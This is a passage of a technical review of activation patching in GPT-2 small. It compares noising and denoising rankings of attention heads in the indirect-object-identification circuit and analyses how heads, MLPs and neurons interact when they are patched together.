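| S-Inhibition | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Name Mover | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 19 |

The PIE ranking includes the heads that write names, but L5H5 is the only one it includes of the nine heads that detect the repetition (the Previous Token, Duplicate Token and Induction heads).

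The TIE ranking has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out heads that PIE ranks highly. The four backup heads that behave like Name Movers rank between 4 and 12 by PIE, but between 15 and 128 by TIE. Three of the four are still in the top 26 by TIE. The worst omission at this cutoff is L9H6, a main Name Mover that drops from rank 2 to rank 142.

Gong and colleagues also found that ablating heads individually in the intact model identifies backup heads poorly. When they ranked heads by the size of their ablation effects, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They used different ablations and a different output measure from those used for the TIE, so this is separate evidence for the same weakness.

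The two lists together contain 23 of the 26 circuit heads. The other three, L10H7, L11H10 and the backup head L11H2, have negative effects under both patches and rank between 141 and 144. A researcher can find them by looking at the bottom of either ranking or by sorting by absolute value.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used denoising, restoring each head's clean output at the last token. L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0 had the largest positive effects and L10H7 had a strong negative one, which matches the PIE ranking. The paper describes this as recovering the IOI circuit, but these are only four of the circuit's 26 heads. Patching at the last token also cannot detect the main contribution of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, which they make at the second "John". The paper calls L10H7 a backup head, although Wang and colleagues classified it as a Negative Name Mover.

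### How the corruption changes the result

Different corruptions remove different information from the sentence. The table compares several for a clean sentence that mentions Mary, John and then John again:

| Names in the corrupted sentence | Which name occurs twice | Are both "Mary" and "John" present? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Charlie (pABC) | None | No |
| John, Mary, Mary | The second | Yes |
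| Mary, John, Mary | The first | Yes |
| Alice, Bob, John | None | No |
| Mary, John, Alice | None | Yes |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that when the names are swapped, the TIE ranking nearly matches the PIE ranking and has none of the four Induction heads in its top 26. Under pABC, by contrast, one of those heads, L5H5, ranks second by TIE.

This is expected if the swap exchanges the two names everywhere, as in the second row. The second name is still the repeated one, and the early heads mainly record its position. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the Duplicate Token and Induction heads together. Activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition heads, while activations from sentences with a different position had at least 88%. A swap that preserves the position therefore leaves these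 heads' outputs almost unchanged, so neither noising nor denoising can detect them.

The S-Inhibition heads would remain partly visible, because they also carry the identity of the repeated name. By patching them from sentences that altered one or both signals, Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference was approximately

2.31p + 0.99t.

Here p is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1 if the name signal is original, 0 if it comes from an unrelated name and −1 if it comes from the other name in the sentence. Reversing only the name signal would lower the logit difference by about 2, compared with 4.6 for reversing only the position signal.

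Zhang and Nanda used denoising with two other corruptions and detected a different set of heads with each. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary" (the third row), they detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads and one of the two main Induction heads, but only one of the three Name Movers. When they replaced the first two names with unrelated ones (the fourth row), they detected all three Name Movers and both Negative Name Movers, but no other heads.

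Both results fit the explanation based on missing names. If the corrupted sentence contains both "Mary" and "John", restoring an S-Inhibition head can move the Name Movers' attention from one name to the other, which changes the metric. The later heads can also respond as usual to a restored Name Mover, which may hide part of its effect. Without "Mary" in the sentence, S-Inhibition heads appear unimportant and Name Movers appear very important.

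The corruption in the last row could test this explanation, because it removes the repetition but keeps both names. Restoring a Duplicate Token or Induction head should then make the Name Movers attend less to "John" and raise the logit difference, so these heads should have larger PIEs than under pABC. The Previous Token heads would still show no effect, because they act just after the first "John", before the two sentences differ.

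Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploratory work, partly because such changes raise the typically low sensitivity of denoising and lower the typically high sensitivity of noising. The pABC results fit this advice. Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest changing all the names to find and confirm all the relevant components. For this circuit, this works fairly well with noising, but denoising then misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name.

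### Prompt variation and prior labels

The PIE of most heads varies widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation across prompt pairs exceeds the absolute value of its mean. The published confidence intervals imply that the four exceptions are L9H9, L9H6 and the two Negative Name Movers.

For heads with a mean near zero, the size of the variation is more informative than whether it exceeds the mean, because almost any variation does. The PIE of the Induction head L6H9 has a standard deviation of only about 0.05, so restoring this head has almost no effect on most prompts. L8H6 has a similar mean but a standard deviation of about 0.3, so restoring it has sizeable effects in both directions, which average to −0.021.

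The TIE also varies. For L9H9, its standard deviation is about 0.6, twice its mean. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, corrupting this head improves the logit difference on about three in ten prompts.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences, too. L5H5 ranks 19th by PIE and L8H6 ranks 133rd, but their average PIEs differ by only 0.041. Most of the heads in between have effects very close to zero, so small changes in the sample of prompts could move them many places. The gap between a head's PIE and its TIE is much more reliable. For L8H6, the 95% confidence interval for INT runs from about 1.17 to 1.30.

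Comparing the rankings with the published circuit also favours the TIE. Wang and colleagues found most of the circuit's heads by path patching, a form of noising in which they inserted pABC activations into clean runs and looked for changes in the logit difference. Heads with a large TIE were therefore more likely to be included. This makes the TIE ranking's 19 matches, compared with 14 for the PIE ranking, weak evidence that noising is the better method.

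The group labels also existed before anyone measured INT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the values mostly agree with these labels, which is easier than discovering the groups from the values alone. For example, L9H7 is labeled a backup head, but its PIE of 0.154 and INT of 0.181 are closer to an S-Inhibition head's than to a typical backup head's. It also attends to the second "John", as the S-Inhibition heads do, so its label may be less informative than its measured effects.

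It is unclear how far the three patterns extend beyond GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* found heads that suppress repeated names in GPT-2 medium, and weaker examples in the Pythia models, so the negative heads probably have counterparts there. The evidence for the other groups is weaker. In Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a small number of heads directly affected the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

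## Effects of patching several components together

Researchers use single-head scores to choose a circuit, then patch the whole circuit, or everything outside it, in one run. The individual scores often don't predict the result.

### Pure and total effects of a set

The definitions still apply if M stands for a set of components and M(a) for all their clean activations. Denoising the set measures its PIE, and noising it measures its TIE. The identities still hold because they use only the four outputs. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* describes grouping the mediators like this as treating them "en bloc". The indirect effect is then everything that passes through at least one member of the set.

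Patched components keep their inserted values, while all the others recompute. Suppose component 1 feeds component 2. If only component 1 is noised, component 2 recomputes, and its new activation may not occur in either unpatched run. If both are noised, component 2 has its activation from the corrupted run, regardless of its input. If only component 2 is noised, component 1 stays clean on its direct route to the output, but component 2's activation reflects component 1's corrupted value. Gao and colleagues exclude this kind of mixture of clean and corrupted values from their decomposition because it cannot be identified from data on people, but it can be computed directly in a patched network.

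Denoising a circuit and noising everything outside it can give different results, even though both aim to combine a clean circuit with a corrupted remainder. Denoising fixes the circuit at its clean values and lets the rest of the model recompute, while noising fixes the rest at its corrupted values and lets the circuit recompute. Suppose a circuit consists of component A, which copies the input. Component B, outside the circuit, copies A, and the output is A + B. The input is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the outputs are 2 and 0. Denoising A also switches B on, so the output is 2 and the whole effect is restored. Noising B holds it at 0, so the output is 1 and only half the effect is preserved. The token embeddings can add to the difference, because they are corrupted when denoising and clean when noising unless the researcher patches them too.

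*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found a related gap in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, between how much of the behaviour a set of sites restored under joint denoising and the effect of setting the same sites to zero in the clean run. The two scores differed by 0.224 to 0.852 in all five test cases. Some of the gap may come from the inserted values, because zero ablation inserts zeros where noising would insert activations from the corrupted run.

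Faithfulness, the usual test of a circuit, corrupts every component outside the circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues write the score as the clean output minus the output with those components corrupted, so a perfect score is 0. This difference is the TIE of those components. If researchers instead report the share of the behaviour that survives, that share is the components' PDE divided by TE. Neither score is the circuit's own PIE, which requires denoising. The difference is a TIE only if the inserted activations come from the paired prompt, so mean ablation does not give a TIE.

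### Adding up effects

Let Y(∅) be the clean output, Y(A) and Y(B) the outputs with one component noised, and Y(AB) the output with both noised. The cross-interaction is whatever the two TIEs leave unexplained:

xINT(A, B) = [Y(∅) − Y(AB)] − [Y(∅) − Y(A)] − [Y(∅) − Y(B)]

= Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(AB) − Y(∅).

Rearranging gives

Y(∅) − Y(AB) = TIE(A) + TIE(B) + xINT(A, B).

The cross-interaction is also the change in A's noising effect once B is already noised, since

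xINT(A, B) = [Y(B) − Y(AB)] − [Y(∅) − Y(A)].

Its sign is easy to confuse with the sign of INT. The table compares the two for gates like those described earlier and for a chain in which B copies A and the output copies B:

| | TIE of A | TIE of B | Joint effect | xINT | INT of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Averaging | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
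| Chain | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

INT is A's effect with a clean bypass minus its effect with a corrupted one, and xINT subtracts in the opposite order. In the three gates, B is A's entire bypass, so xINT equals −INT. This doesn't hold in the chain, where xINT is negative because noising B after A changes nothing, but A has the same effect under both patches. A negative xINT is therefore not enough to tell an AND gate from two components in series.

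For a set C of any size, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ TIE + Σ xINT(T),

where the second sum covers every subset T of C with at least two members. The cross-interaction of a subset is

xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R),

summed over all subsets R of T, including the empty one and T itself. For three components, this is

Y(∅) − Y(A) − Y(B) − Y(C) + Y(AB) + Y(AC) + Y(BC) − Y(ABC).

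In the proof, we count how often each output appears. Y(AB), for example, has a minus sign in the pair's term and a plus sign in the triple's, so it cancels. Only Y(∅) and the output with everything noised remain. Replacing each TIE with PIE + INT splits the joint effect into pure effects, individual interactions and cross-interactions.

The theorem is an accounting identity, so it does not limit the size of any term. In an OR gate with three inputs, every TIE and every pairwise xINT is zero and the triple term is 1, so noising the inputs one at a time and in pairs would show no effect.

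### The IOI circuit and the other heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised groups of heads in GPT-2 small on their 1,000 pairs of IOI and pABC prompts:

| Heads noised | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Noising every head lowers the logit difference less than noising the circuit alone does, and this holds for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Noising the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is clean but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is noised, so the cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52.

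Noising all the attention heads at every position reproduces the corrupted output exactly, so 3.68 is the total effect and a useful point of comparison. Both prompts end with the same token, "to", and only attention heads move information between tokens, so once every head has its corrupted output, the last token's residual stream is the same as in the corrupted run.

The circuit's TIE is thus 129% of TE, and its PDE is about −1.07. Without a working circuit, the clean remainder of the model pushes the output towards "John". The other heads' TIE of 1.44 is the circuit's faithfulness score, so about 61% of the total effect survives when those heads are corrupted. These same heads work against the right answer when the circuit is corrupted, so the remaining 39% is not what they contribute by themselves.

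The published values for single heads can be used to decompose the circuit's 4.75. The 26 PIEs add up to 3.51 and the 26 INTs to 2.15, so the TIEs add up to 5.66, and the cross-interactions within the circuit must total −0.91. This correction is fairly small, but it is the sum of more than 67 million terms, one for each subset of two or more heads, and some of the pairwise terms are large.

### Which heads interact with which

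Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured xINT between each of the four S-Inhibition heads and each of the nine earlier heads that detect the repeated name. All 36 values are negative, and they add up to −3.49. The largest in magnitude is −0.503, between L8H6 and the Induction head L5H5. These two heads have TIEs of 1.214 and 1.082, but noising both lowers the logit difference by only 1.79. A serial route produces this pattern, since L8H6 passes on information that L5H5 supplies.

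The eight xINT values between S-Inhibition heads and Negative Name Movers are all positive and add up to 2.62. Noising L8H6 halves the harm that the negative heads do, changing L10H7's TIE from −1.25 to −0.62 and L11H10's from −0.83 to −0.41. Without L8H6 the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the negative heads have less to suppress. This, rather than redundancy, explains the positive values. xINT is positive when an effect becomes more positive, as a harmful effect does when it shrinks.

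L5H5 and L10H7 both have a positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the same S-Inhibition heads have opposite signs. A head's INT combines its interactions with the whole bypass, so we cannot tell from INT alone which other heads are responsible or how they are related.

The backup heads are a clearer case. If they stand in for the Name Movers, their effects should grow once all three Name Movers are noised:

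| Backup head | INT | TIE | TIE with the Name Movers noised |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| L10H1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| L10H6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| L9H0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| L10H2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| L11H2 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 |
| L11H9 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| L9H7 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 |

The first four heads most resemble Name Movers, and their negative INTs suggest redundancy, but three of them barely respond. L11H2 responds most, switching from harmful to helpful, although its INT is almost zero. Someone using INT to look for the Name Movers' backups would therefore start with the wrong heads. L10H10's lack of response is a net result, because noising the Name Mover L9H9 alone raises L10H10's effect by 0.050.

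Gong and colleagues found that the backups do respond when the Name Movers are set to zero. The average effect of ablating one backup rose from 0.046 to 0.102. This conflicts with the table less than it seems to, because the table's average also rises, from about 0.06 to 0.19. L11H2 accounts for more than half of that increase, and the averages don't show how differently the eight heads behave.

Gong and colleagues also ablated the backups as a group. Ablating the eight backups lowered the logit difference by 0.30, about as much as ablating the three Name Movers (0.28), but ablating all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30. Ablating the backups therefore lowers it by 1.02 when the Name Movers are already ablated, more than three times as much as when they are intact. These are effects of zero ablation rather than natural effects, but the same decomposition applies and gives a cross-interaction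 of 0.72 between the two groups.

A circuit can be faithful without including such backups. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a second test, completeness, which checks whether the circuit responds to the loss of some heads as the full model does. Gong and colleagues score incompleteness as the difference between the two responses. This score equals the size of the cross-interaction between the removed heads and everything outside the circuit. A circuit with the Name Movers but no backups scored 0.47. Adding the eight heads that their method ranked highest reduced the score to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit.

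### MLPs and neurons

Joint effects can also exceed the sum of the individual effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the early MLPs in GPT-2 small on the greater-than task and measured the average logit of the correct year endings minus that of the others. Ablating MLP1 lowered this difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of 0.891.

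Earlier work had described these MLPs mostly as a chain, with each relying on the ones before it. In a pure chain, every xINT would be negative, as it is between MLP0 and each of the next three MLPs. The positive value of 0.216 between MLP1 and MLP2 suggests that their functions overlap. These figures come from mean ablation, but inserting activations from the corrupted prompt in each pair gives a similar cross-interaction of 0.194.

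The gender-bias experiments of Vig and colleagues show a far larger discrepancy. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of the individual neurons at the profession word add up to 4.0, while patching all of them together gives an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures are 2.9 and 225.2. These are denoising effects, so the individual effects being summed are PIEs. Vig and colleagues concluded that the neurons work synergistically.

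The ratio metric could produce much of this gap without any synergy in the logits, because effects that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. If 1,000 neurons each raised the ratio by 0.474%, their separate effects would add up to 4.74, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 113, an effect of 112. Real neurons are not this uniform, and those in successive layers partly carry the same information, so this calculation doesn't show that the true logit effects are additive. Repeating the comparison with logit differences would show how much synergy remains.

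For attention heads on Winobias, Vig and colleagues found that the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the version of GPT-2. They took this to mean that heads work mostly independently. These effects are small enough that the ratio scale distorts them little, but the result doesn't hold for heads in general, because the IOI heads are a counterexample.

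### Limiting the search

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so measuring every cross-interaction is impossible. Measuring only single heads and pairs can miss the whole effect, as the three-input OR gate shows. Dividing the total effect among individual paths is harder still. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* counts 24 ways to divide it for two mediators when the first affects the second, and (2ⁿ)! ways for n mediators, which is 40,320 for three.

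A greedy search adds one component at a time, which avoids testing most subsets. Vig and colleagues repeatedly added the head that most increased the joint indirect effect, and ten heads were enough to match the effect of all 144. Selecting those ten takes about 1,400 patched runs per prompt pair. Their simpler alternative picks the heads with the largest separate effects, which ignores interactions. Like single patches, a greedy search can miss both inputs of an AND gate under denoising, or of an OR gate under noising.

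Gong and colleagues narrow the question to a single known set of heads. Removing that set changes another head's effect by the sum of all the cross-interactions between that head and any part of the set, so the interactions don't have to be measured separately. For the three Name Movers and 141 candidates, their method takes 283 evaluations, while measuring every candidate–Name Mover pair takes 567. On the ranking test described earlier, it scored 94.1% and the pairwise version 92.7%. The small difference suggests that pairwise terms contain most of the useful information here. Since the method returns only the sum, interactions of opposite sign can still cancel.

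Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest clustering components by function and searching over the clusters. Treating the seven groups of the IOI circuit as units would leave only 127 combinations to noise. Wang and colleagues found the backups through such group knockouts, but they had already worked out by hand what the heads did. Vaidvanathan and colleagues hope that automated interpretability agents could do that work instead. They also warn that interactions between components will be hard to interpret when a function is spread across many of them.
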